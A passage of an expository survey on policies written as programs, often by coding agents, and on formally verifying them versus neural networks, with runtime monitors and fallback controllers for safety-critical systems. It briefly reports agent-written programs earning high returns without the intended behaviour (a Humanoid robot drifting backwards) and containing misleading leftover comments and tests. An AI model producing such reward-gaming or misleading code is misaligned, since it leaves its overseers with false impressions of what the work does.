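The program also limits the target to between −1 and 1, and sets it to 0 if its magnitude is below 0.05. Suppose a wave crest fills the window, with readings of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0 at the start, middle and end and an average of 1.2. The mean is 0.2, the curve is 0.4 and the other two quantities are 0, so the shape is about 0.57. Eleven steps later, the first jet's target is −0.17. If the jet was at rest, its action moves 16% of the way there, to −0.027. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to the jet, and the agent included it without being told to.

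An engineer can test such a law piece by piece. In the turbulent channel, Garnier and colleagues removed the step that measures the flow near each wall relative to that wall's average, and the score fell almost to zero. Reversing a sign on one wall also ruined the score, so the law depends on local differences in the flow.

The programs had mixed success on harder versions of the tasks. A program for the flow around a cylinder scored −0.62 when the flow was faster relative to its viscosity, and recovered to 0.24 only after more search. The film program needed about 500 more episodes to control ten jets instead of five, but the agent kept the program's structure and changed only a few constants, such as the delay, which went from 11 steps to 8. The adapted program beat the best network.

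The published programs have only 6 to 16 lines of pseudocode, but some are less informative than they look. The program for one cylinder task multiplies all the observations by a list of fitted weights, which the pseudocode shows as a single letter. Two others ignore the observations and follow a fixed timetable, so they can't respond to a disturbance. Another uses a direct reading of the lift force when the simulator provides one, and the network may not have had that reading.

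The study also offers some of the clearest evidence that search had been limiting synthesised programs. Four coding agents worked on seven of the tasks with the same instructions, rules and simulator budget. Their average normalised scores were 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. All four could write the same programs, so the differences reflect how well each one searched. Comparisons with the synthesisers of 2018 can't isolate the effect of search, because Python also allows loops, memory and planning, which the earlier policy languages left out.

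### Fitted numbers and changed physics

Because language models are poor at guessing constants, *Code to Control* splits the work for MuJoCo robots. A language model writes 14 formulas, called features, such as the robot's forward speed, the difference between its front and back legs, or a sine wave that sets a rhythm. A random search then fits a matrix W, which turns the features into motor commands:

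action = W × features(observation, time), limited to the allowed range

W contains 84 numbers for HalfCheetah's six motors. The program scored 3,959 and ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. Its return was about a third of that of Weng's HalfCheetah program, which, unlike this one, plans ahead.

For Atari, the language model chose the constants itself. The programs beat a PPO network trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to it on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They needed fewer than 60,000 steps of practice on most games. But each run's score is its best single episode, so luck may have raised some results.

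The study also tested transfer in Flappy Bird, where the player flaps to steer a falling bird through gaps between pipes. Three programs learned the normal game and were then tested under eight changes to its physics or layout. All three survived stronger gravity, air resistance, a sudden increase in gravity and narrower gaps without any adjustment. Refitting a program's constants after it failed restored full survival in three of five cases and helped in the other two. Refitting could not make up for reversed gravity, which requires different rules. The study did not test the PPO network under the same changes, so it can't show that programs transfer better than the network.

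A high return also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The Humanoid program achieved a return of 473, but in a typical episode the robot ended up 0.44 metres behind where it had started. The return came from a reward for each step the robot stayed upright. The Walker2d program achieved a return of 1,389 but moved the robot only 3 metres in 1,000 steps. Simple formulas can achieve far higher returns on Humanoid, as the linear laws discussed earlier did.

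### What the models already know

A language model may already have read a game's manual, its source code and other people's solutions. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) found that their model reproduced the layout of a standard maze from its published documentation, even without internet access, so they built a new maze.

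They also generated random grid worlds with unfamiliar types of square, some of which could send the agent back to the start or end the episode. The model had no information about which type did what, so its programs estimated the effects from experience and calculated a route. The programs matched the best networks in all five worlds, although in two of them neither the programs nor the networks found a good solution. General knowledge of planning methods can therefore help even when the task is new.

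The programs matched or beat the best network in 15 of 19 environments. All four losses were on MuJoCo robots, where the policy sets the force at each joint. The programs did well with a robot arm whose actions move the hand directly. In the MuJoCo tasks, the language model wrote only simple proportional controllers, so a better search might narrow the gap.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on games in which players must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Networks trained together often develop conventions that other partners cannot follow. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, the best earlier method scored 6 when policies from separate training runs played together, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172. Coding agents scored higher than the earlier methods on all six layouts in this test.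 They probably did not do so by remembering the layouts, at least in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which could not name any of them correctly.

In the card game Hanabi, the programs scored lower than the strongest networks, both when playing with copies of themselves and when playing with partners from separate runs. Chirra and colleagues then trained a network while encouraging it to choose the same actions as a program. The program served as the teacher, which reverses the usual order of distillation. The network scored about as well as the strongest earlier networks, and it did better than any other method when playing with bots that follow human habits of play.

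### Long routes and complicated rules

Weng's approach showed a weakness on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long routes and few rewards. One run scored 400 points with a fixed list of 86 moves, each lasting several steps. The list works from one particular start and ignores what happens on the screen. Weng also switched off the random repetition of actions that researchers often add to Atari games. With it on, a fixed list would probably soon fail. A general solution would need to recognise where the player is and recover from mistakes.

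Complicated rules also cause difficulties for coding agents. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, entered agents in 12 games from a university programming contest, against 1,920 programs from its archive. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's coding tool, came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. No agent came first in the remaining six games.

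In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, an agent climbed from 41st place to second through a series of small fixes, such as no longer counting dead miners as occupying a mine. Other edits dropped it to 43rd and 46th, and it had to restore an earlier version. In three of the games with long rules, the same agent improved at first and then stalled.

Perception also limits these programs. The Atari programs in *Code to Control* and in the work of Kuang and colleagues received a ready-made list of objects. Weng's agent wrote its own detectors. Its program for VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, finds enemies and supplies by colour and shape. Weng doubts that this approach could handle ordinary photographs without a neural network.

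### Length, cost and coupling complexity

Programs written by language models vary far more in length than earlier synthesised programs. The line counts for Pong and Flappy Bird in this table exclude comments and blank lines.

| Program | Length |
|---|---|
| Flow control, Garnier and colleagues | 6–16 lines of pseudocode |
| Pong, *Code to Control* | 19 lines |
| LunarLander, Guo and colleagues | 59 lines |
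| Flappy Bird, *Code to Control* | 62 lines |
| Three Atari games, Kuang and colleagues | 125–146 lines |
| Dorado, Yang and colleagues | at least 477 lines |

The Dorado figure comes from the line numbers in the published edits. Weng's Breakout program has 14 adjustable settings for its rules, while the whole 2018 TORCS driver has ten numbers.

Writing these programs is fairly cheap. Codex cost Garnier and colleagues about $12 per task. The finished programs are also fast. Those in *Code to Control* chose an action in 11 microseconds, compared with 77 for the PPO network.

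Most of the shorter programs are readable, but parts of them are misleading. The Flappy Bird program does nothing whether its three tests of the bird's speed pass or fail, but a reader could easily conclude that it adjusts for a fast fall. In the Pong program, a comment describes looking about ten steps ahead, while the code looks five steps ahead. The agent may have left the tests and the comment behind when it changed the rules around them.

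For longer programs, Weng proposes measuring coupling complexity instead of length. This is the number of connected rules, states, tests and past decisions that an edit must take into account at once. A 500-line program with separate parts and good tests may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may be almost impossible to change safely. In the last Breakout repair, for example, the agent had to consider two rules together because the one that broke the ball's loop had begun to interfere with the one for returning the ball.

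Weng gives no way to calculate coupling complexity, and the idea concerns whoever maintains the program. Tests and logs let a coding agent keep improving a program long after the person who has to approve it can no longer understand it as a whole. In the Atari runs, Weng tried to limit the growth in complexity by instructing the agent to simplify the code after every new best score and check that the score had not fallen.

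## What can be proved about a program and about a network

A proof can show that a program never does certain things, even when the program is too long for anyone to understand as a whole. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Proofs about a policy's output alone are easy for small programs and feasible for some networks. Proving that a car stays on the road is much harder for both, because the proof also needs a model of how the car moves.

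### Bounding the accelerator

A test runs a policy on a limited number of inputs, but a proof usually has to cover infinitely many, so it works with ranges instead of single readings. For example, a proof about the accelerator program that Verma and colleagues found for TORCS in 2018 might show that the program's output stays within a limit for every engine speed (RPM) from 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic replaces each reading with its range and computes the lowest and highest result of every operation. When the target is 0.44, the current error lies between 0.44 − 1 = −0.56 and 0.44 − 0 = 0.44. Multiplying these bounds by 3.97 gives the range of the proportional term, and the same method gives the ranges of the other two terms.

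| Term | Target 0.44 | Target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −2.22 to 1.75 | −2.38 to 1.59 |
| Integral (five readings) | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| Derivative | −48.79 to 48.79 | −48.79 to 48.79 |
| Total | −51.04 to 50.56 | −51.20 to 50.40 |

The output therefore lies between about −51.2 and 50.6, whichever branch runs. Verma and colleagues published bounds of −54.53 and 53.03, which are looser but also correct.

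Interval arithmetic slightly overestimates the range here because it treats each use of a reading as a separate quantity. Its minimum of −51.20 would require all five readings in the integral term to be 1, but also the second-latest of them to be 0 in the derivative term. The true minimum is −51.19. The excess can build up over a long calculation.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can avoid this overestimate by searching for inputs that break the property, such as readings between 0 and 1 that produce an output above 53.03. Any such inputs are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the property. The accelerator program is easy to check because each of its two branches is a weighted sum of readings.

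The bound is nearly useless in practice because TORCS limits the accelerator to between 0 and 1, so an output of 50 has the same effect as an output of 1. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the proof as a demonstration for systems where such a bound could be critical.

### A limit on sudden changes

They also proved that the accelerator changes smoothly under certain conditions. If the last six changes in RPM, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 0.006, the output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. We can check this by hand:

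1. The derivative term depends on the difference between two successive changes in RPM. It can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.293.
2. The proportional term can change by at most 3.97 × 0.006, or 0.024.
3. The integral term replaces its oldest reading with a new one, which changes it by at most 0.01 × 0.006, a negligible amount.
4. If the car enters or leaves the narrow band around the centre line, the target changes by 0.04. This adds up to 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or 0.161.

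The total is just under 0.48. This property is more useful than the overall bound, but 0.49 is still almost half of full throttle. The condition is also strict, since a single change in RPM from 0.41 to 0.42 breaks it, and then the proof guarantees nothing about the next action.

### Robustness of trees

Another property of a policy alone is robustness, which is how far an observation can move before the action changes. In an ordinary decision tree, each leaf covers a box of observations, so Bastani and colleagues measured robustness at an observation as the distance to the nearest box with a different action.

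This took less than 2.9 seconds per observation for their 769-node Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree copied with DAgger. They also tested a neural policy with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four observations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Kohler and colleagues object that these timings compare different software as well as different policies. The two tree timings are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that verification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

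### Adding a model of the environment

A proof that a car stays on the road has to cover the closed loop, which is the policy together with the system it controls. Proving a limit on the accelerator isn't enough. The solver needs equations that give the next state from the current state and action, and it has to apply them over many steps.

Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, they only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then covers every later bounce.

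The solver found a counterexample to the claim that the tree never loses. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The network that the tree was trained to imitate did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others.

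Inala and colleagues checked their parking program in a similar way, allowing for small errors in the model of the car. With an error tolerance of 0.1, a solver proved that the program avoids collisions for up to seven modes in a row. With a tolerance of 0.24, it found a case where the car hits the one in front. The proof succeeded after they made the car change direction at a distance of 0.5 from its neighbours. They had earlier edited the same program for speed by making the opposite change, letting the car get closer to its neighbours.

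### Inductive invariants and barrier certificates

Following a system step by step works only for a limited time. On CartPole, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for ten steps, while an episode in their tests lasted 200. A proof for all time usually needs an inductive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
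3. From any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

A barrier certificate is a function E that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and that never increases from one step to the next. The system therefore starts in the set of states where E is zero or negative and can never leave it.

Suppose a policy halves a car's distance x from the centre line at every step. The car starts within 1 metre of the line and leaves the road at 3 metres. The function E(x) = x² − 4 is a barrier certificate. E is at least 5 off the road and at most −3 at the start. Each step changes E to x²/4 − 4, so E never increases and the car never leaves the road.

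A related tool, the Lyapunov function, can be used to prove that a system settles at its target. Its value keeps falling until the system gets there, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A controller can score perfectly on CartPole without settling, since the pole only has to stay up, and neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore copied a tree from a conventional controller. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree brings the system to rest from any start within 0.03 of the target in each variable.

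### Programs built around their proofs

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a program and its invariant together:

1. Fit a linear formula to a trained network's actions, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
2. Use a solver to look for a polynomial barrier certificate that covers all the starting states.
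3. If the solver finds none, shrink the region of starting states and return to step 1.
4. If it finds one, choose a starting state that no proof covers yet, and repeat until the proofs cover them all.

The finished program uses the invariants as its `if` conditions. For the Duffing oscillator, a textbook system with a position x and a velocity y, it needed two formulas:

```
if 20.9*x^4 + 2.9*x^3*y + ... + 53.7*y^2 - 680 <= 0:
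    return 0.39*x - 1.41*y
else if 12.8*x^4 + 0.9*x^3*y + ... + 40.4*y^2 - 619 <= 0:
    return 0.88*x - 2.34*y
```

The full version of the first condition has 12 terms. An engineer can read the two control formulas easily, but few people could picture the region where each one applies. A program can therefore be provably safe and still hard to understand.

Zhu and colleagues found safe programs for all 15 of their tasks, which ranged from blood sugar control to a line of eight cars. No program had more than four branches, and the search took 41 seconds to 20 minutes. The original networks broke the safety rules on eight of the tasks in 1,000 simulated runs per task. But the programs took 1.03 to 3.5 times as many steps to settle as the networks did under a runtime monitor.

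The researchers also varied the degree of the polynomial, which is the highest total power in any term.

| Task | State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found in 2 hours | 23 s | 24 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | none found in 2 hours | 24 s | 25 s |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 173 s | 540 s | none found in 2 hours |

A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables and 735,471 in 16. In the main experiments, the eight-car program had only one branch, while the pendulum program had three under a tighter safety limit. The difficulty of these proofs therefore depended more on the system than on the program's length.

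### Training a program to pass verification

A safe program can fail verification because the method overestimates the set of states the system can reach. Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that region to calculate the next. Each region is slightly too large, and the excess can build up until a region includes an unsafe state that the system would never reach.

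*Verification-Guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses this failure as a training signal. Its tool, VEL, measures how far the calculated regions extend beyond what the specification allows. It makes small random changes to the program's constants, reruns the verifier and moves the constants in the direction that reduces the violation. When the violation reaches zero, the program is proved correct, including between the moments when it acts.

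VEL produced proved programs for all 14 tasks. Seven passed without adjustment. The others had performed well in simulation but needed 2 to 196 seconds of further training and checking. Wang and Zhu also timed two verifiers on small neural policies for the same tasks.

| Task | Final program | Network, ReachNN* | Network, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 s | 57 s | not proved |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 s | not proved | 1,512 s |
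| CartPole | 9 s | not proved | not proved |
| MountainCar | 233 s | not applicable | 52 s |

These networks, with two or three layers of 16 to 64 units, were far smaller than the TORCS network. The comparison is only a rough guide because the verifiers differ, and Wang and Zhu did not intend it to rank the tools. MountainCar is an exception, which they attribute to VEL not yet being optimised for systems that combine continuous motion with abrupt changes.

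Speed matters because VEL runs the verifier many times while adjusting a program. A search that needs hundreds of checks is impractical if each one takes half an hour.

### What network verifiers can handle

In 2018, Verma and colleagues ruled out verifying their driving network because Reluplex had until then handled networks at most 300 units wide, half the width of theirs. If all 1,800 units in the network's three main layers can be on or off, there are 2^1800 combinations, compared with two branches in the accelerator program.

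Modern verifiers calculate bounds that hold for many combinations at once, and divide the problem further only where the bounds are too loose. Reluplex was tested on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A commercial engineering toolbox from MathWorks now includes a worked example of proving properties of such networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

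The benchmark comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which again compared the tools' speed and how well they scale. The limits of Reluplex are therefore no longer good evidence that a network is too large to verify.

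Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed to verify a network still rose steeply with its size. They generated 500 random questions per task about small networks with up to two layers of 16 units. For a lunar lander, such a question might be whether the policy ever fires its engine towards the ground when it is already low. The times are for cases where the verifier proved that the action could not occur. They left out decision trees because those need different software, so the test can't show whether programs are easier to verify than networks.

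Proving closed-loop properties of networks is a separate field with its own competition. Five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026, with 12 benchmarks each year. Neither ReachNN* nor Verisig took part in either year, so the timings from 2023 probably understate what current tools can do.

### Proofs written by language models

Proofs about larger programs used to take experts years. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some proofs of this kind. A computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

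This weakens the case for keeping a policy to a few lines so that experts have time to prove things about it. It is probably feasible to prove properties of the code itself for a policy of several hundred lines, like those that coding agents write for complicated games. These properties include that the policy never divides by zero, always produces an action and never outputs a force above a set limit.

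Proving closed-loop safety for a car is a different problem from proving that a program has no memory errors, because the proof relies on equations for the tyres, engine and road rather than on the precisely written rules of a programming language. A language model could help by proposing a function to serve as a barrier certificate, since checking such a function is usually easier than finding one. But success with proofs about ordinary software is not evidence that language models can find a certificate for a complicated vehicle.

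Small programs also keep some of their advantage when a search has to verify thousands of candidates. Otherwise, a program's form probably matters more than its length. A long program made of separate rules may be easier to verify than a short one that plans ahead with a built-in simulator, because the proof for the short program has to cover everything the simulator might predict.

### What a proof leaves out

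The bounds on the TORCS accelerator hold even if a sensor is faulty, as long as its reading stays in range. If the RPM sensor fails and reads 0, the program reacts as if the engine had stopped. The proportional term alone is then at least 3.97 × 0.40, or 1.59, so the car gets full gas until the sensor recovers. The proof doesn't rule this out. A closed-loop proof has the same weakness if it assumes that the policy observes the true state. When the observations come from a camera and a neural network, a proof about the program alone can't rule out that the network misses a pedestrian.

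The model of the environment may also be wrong. The CartPole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Zhu and colleagues modelled motion in steps of 0.01 seconds, and they note that this can be inaccurate for some systems. Their method can allow for disturbances, such as bends in the road for a lane-keeping car, but only up to a limit set in advance. If the system changes, the proof no longer applies. After they lengthened the CartPole pole by 0.15 metres, their method took 239 seconds to find a new program and proof.

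Sometimes there is no model of the environment to base a proof on. Bastani and colleagues proved that their decision tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, but they could not prove the same for the Atari version because they had no equations for that game.

A proof can also cover only a narrow range of starting states. For adaptive cruise control, Wang and Zhu proved that the program works when the following car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.05.

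Finally, someone has to choose the right property to prove. A car that never moves satisfies a rule against collisions, so Wang and Zhu's specifications can require a program to reach a goal as well as avoid danger. Kohler and colleagues say that how to write questions that cover every risk is an open problem. A sensible requirement may not suit a new use either. Zhu and colleagues first required a pendulum to stay within 90 degrees of upright, then tightened the limit to 30 degrees to represent a Segway, which must not tilt as far. The network that had been safe under the old limit broke the new one 41 times in 1,000 runs, and they had to find a new program and a new proof.

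## Choosing a controller for safety-critical use

A program that scores lower than a network can still be the better controller if the accidents it prevents outweigh the performance it loses. Engineers need failure rates to make that comparison, but for aircraft they can't measure these by testing alone, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. Proofs and readable code provide part of the missing evidence. Engineers can also keep most of a network's performance by running the network in normal conditions and having a simple, checked controller take over in dangerous situations.

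### The break-even rule

Let f_N and f_P be the number of failures per hour with the network and with the program. C is the cost of one failure, and G is the performance given up per hour by using the program, in the same units as C. The program is the better choice when

(f_N − f_P) × C > G

Suppose a warehouse truck earns $5 more per hour with a neural network than with a synthesised program, and a collision costs $1 million. The program is the better financial choice if it prevents more than one collision every 200,000 hours. If a collision costs $10,000, it has to prevent more than one every 2,000 hours.

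The PROPEL experiments in TORCS provide data for a rough comparison of crash risk and speed. On Aalborg, 40% of the network's runs crashed, compared with 12% for the PROPEL program, which was 46 seconds per lap slower. If a run is picked at random to race one lap, the program is better than the network when avoiding a crash is worth more than 46/0.28, or about 164 seconds. PROPEL's tree crashed in 16% of runs and was only nine seconds slower than the network, so it is better than the network when avoiding a crash is worth more than about 38 seconds. In practice, an engineer would discard any controller that crashed in the simulator, so the failures that matter most in this calculation are those that testing has not revealed.

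Better performance can also prevent accidents. A network that brakes earlier than the program has both a lower failure rate and a higher return, which can make the left side of the inequality negative.

The law usually limits the failure rate of life-critical systems, whatever their benefits, so the rule applies only to controllers that already meet the limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli put the usual requirement at a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

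### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a failure-free test must last until this chance falls to 5%. That happens when λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

failure-free hours needed ≈ 3/λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

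| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 | 25 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Testing is therefore enough for the warehouse truck, at least for a company with a large fleet, but not for an airliner. A single copy of the controller would have to run for 342,000 years without failing to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and one failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

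Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years. If the controller acts ten times per second, the chance of a fatal error in any one action must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

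Butler and Finelli also examined whether repairing a program after each failure would help. In an earlier experiment with ordinary software, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a curve in which each repair cuts the failure rate about fourfold. Even at that rate, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Coding agents also repair programs after they fail. They can fix common faults quickly, but each remaining fault takes longer to show up.

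Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Simulation makes this much testing more feasible. A thousand computers, each running a simulator a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. But this would only establish the failure rate in the simulator, which can be a poor guide to the failure rate elsewhere. Even within TORCS, the networks that finished their training track crashed on the next one.

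### What proof and inspection add

A proof of safety divides the failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = (failures while the proof's assumptions hold) + (failures while they don't)

For the proved property, the first part is zero, so it doesn't need billions of hours of testing. The second part remains, and includes faulty sensors, a road more slippery than the model allows, and any harm that the property doesn't cover.

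Suppose a proof assumes a minimum tyre grip, the grip falls below it once in a million hours, and one such event in a hundred causes a crash. The crash rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target of 10⁻⁹. But engineers can measure how often the assumption fails by recording tyre grip on ordinary vehicles, without waiting for crashes. Supporting a rate of one in a million hours takes 3 million hours of records, while supporting the 10⁻⁹ target directly would take 3 billion. Engineers would still need separate evidence for the one-in-a-hundred figure.

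Reading a program can reveal faults that no test or proof was designed to find. An engineer reading the 2018 accelerator program can see from the formula that an engine-speed sensor stuck at zero gives full gas, and can then repair the fault. But reading doesn't produce a failure rate, and a reader who finds nothing wrong may have missed something.

Inspecting a network's weights provides almost no evidence of safety, so engineers have to rely on tests and network verifiers. This difference in evidence may matter more than any difference in true failure rates, because an engineer may be unable to show that a network crashes less often than the program, even if it does.

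### The program alone

The simplest arrangement is to use the program for everything, so any loss of performance applies all the time. The loss was 13% and 45% of lap time for the 2018 programs in TORCS, and zero on several flow-control tasks where programs written by coding agents matched or beat the networks. When the program performs as well as the network, G is zero and any reduction in failures justifies using it.

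Programs also suit the testing methods that aviation already uses. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why structural coverage, a standard measure of how much of the code the tests have run, doesn't work for networks. A program with two branches needs at least one test for each, so missing coverage points to untested behaviour. In a network, every input activates all the units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage without showing how the network handles other inputs.

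A program used on its own has no backup when its rules don't fit a situation. It keeps applying them, and every vehicle with the same program makes the same mistake.

### A network with a monitor and a simple fallback

The Simplex architecture uses the network most of the time and keeps a simpler controller ready. Engineers first proposed it as a way to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

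- The high-performance controller, here a neural network, has no guarantee of safety.
- The safe controller is simple enough to check thoroughly.
- The runtime monitor decides at each step which of the two controls the system.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the safe controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds whether the network can keep driving. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. The monitor also has to allow for the worst the network could do before the next check. If the network accelerated at 3 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, the car would cover 2.0 metres and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the network drive as long as the obstacle is more than about 43.2 metres away, and otherwise makes the safe controller brake.

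The slowdown depends on how often the fallback takes over. If the 2018 program drove 10% of each lap on Aalborg and the network drove the rest, the lap would take roughly 0.9 × 109.7 + 0.1 × 158.9, or 115 seconds. That is 4.5% slower than the network alone, compared with 45% for the program alone. This estimate ignores any time lost in switching. In a direct measurement by Zhu and colleagues, programs working alone took 1.03 to 3.5 times as many steps to settle a system as monitored networks did.

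A fallback that never returns control to the network would lose much more performance. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe this as the traditional design in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version returns control to the network after the danger has passed and can retrain the network while the system runs. They applied it to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching in both directions.

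Some systems have no simple controller that anyone can prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. One way is to keep a backup plan that has already passed a safety check. A monitor accepts a neural network's next action only if a new safe plan exists from the resulting state, and otherwise carries out the old plan. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

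The protection depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model. If the road in the example is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the monitor still switches at the same distance, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

The network and its monitor can also fail from the same cause. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in a million of them. If the two errors are independent, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if one in a thousand of the network's errors comes from fog that also blinds the monitor's camera, the rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, because no practical experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

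In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks why the secondary system in these designs is the backup and not the main system, if it can guarantee safe performance. The break-even rule suggests that the fallback may be safe but too slow or too cautious to use all the time. If it performs well enough for constant use, the network adds complexity for no benefit.

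### Training inside a proved safe region

Simplex protects a network in use, but a network that learns on a real robot can also cause accidents during training. Verifying the network after every update would take too long, since checking even a small network once could take 25 minutes in Wang and Zhu's tests.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, avoid verifying the network. Their method, REVEL, repeats the following steps:

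1. **Lift.** Take a program that a solver has proved safe and combine it with a network. The network's action goes ahead only if a worst-case model predicts that the system will stay inside the region covered by the proof. Otherwise the program acts.
2. **Update.** Train the network by gradient descent. The check stays in place, so exploration remains within the safe region.
3. **Project.** Find a new program that imitates the combined policy and is also provably safe, then return to step 1.

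REVEL's loop resembles PROPEL's, but REVEL uses the program as a shield that blocks unsafe actions, instead of adding the program's output to the network's.

REVEL kept exploration safe in many situations where Constrained Policy Optimization did not. Constrained Policy Optimization limits a network's unsafe behaviour only on average during training, so individual accidents can still happen. Anderson and colleagues also found that REVEL could discover better policies than earlier methods for verified exploration. Both comparisons are with other methods designed for safety, which also restrict what a network can try.

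REVEL probably prevents the network from learning any manoeuvre that leaves the region proved safe, even one that is safe in reality. A pessimistic model shrinks this region and blocks more of the useful actions, while an optimistic model allows dangerous actions, so the proof no longer guarantees the robot's safety.

### Verifying the network itself

Engineers can sometimes keep the network and prove properties of it directly. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft whose networks became a benchmark for verifiers. The system's advice originally came from a very large table. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a fraction of the memory, at the risk of introducing new errors.

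Each network receives a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A typical property is that the network must not advise "no conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The 2017 verifier Reluplex proved properties like this for many of the networks and found inputs on which some networks violated other properties.

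Verifying a network does not change it, so performance can drop only if the engineers have to retrain it or choose a smaller one that the verifier can handle. Verification has worked well for ACAS Xu because the inputs are few and meaningful. A network that receives camera images has many thousands of inputs, and nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing an approaching aircraft.

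The properties also cover only the situations that somebody thought to describe, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in other situations. Each property concerns a single piece of advice. Ruling out collisions needs a closed-loop proof, because a collision depends on a sequence of advice, the pilot's or autopilot's response and the other aircraft's movements.

### Readable form or evidence of safety

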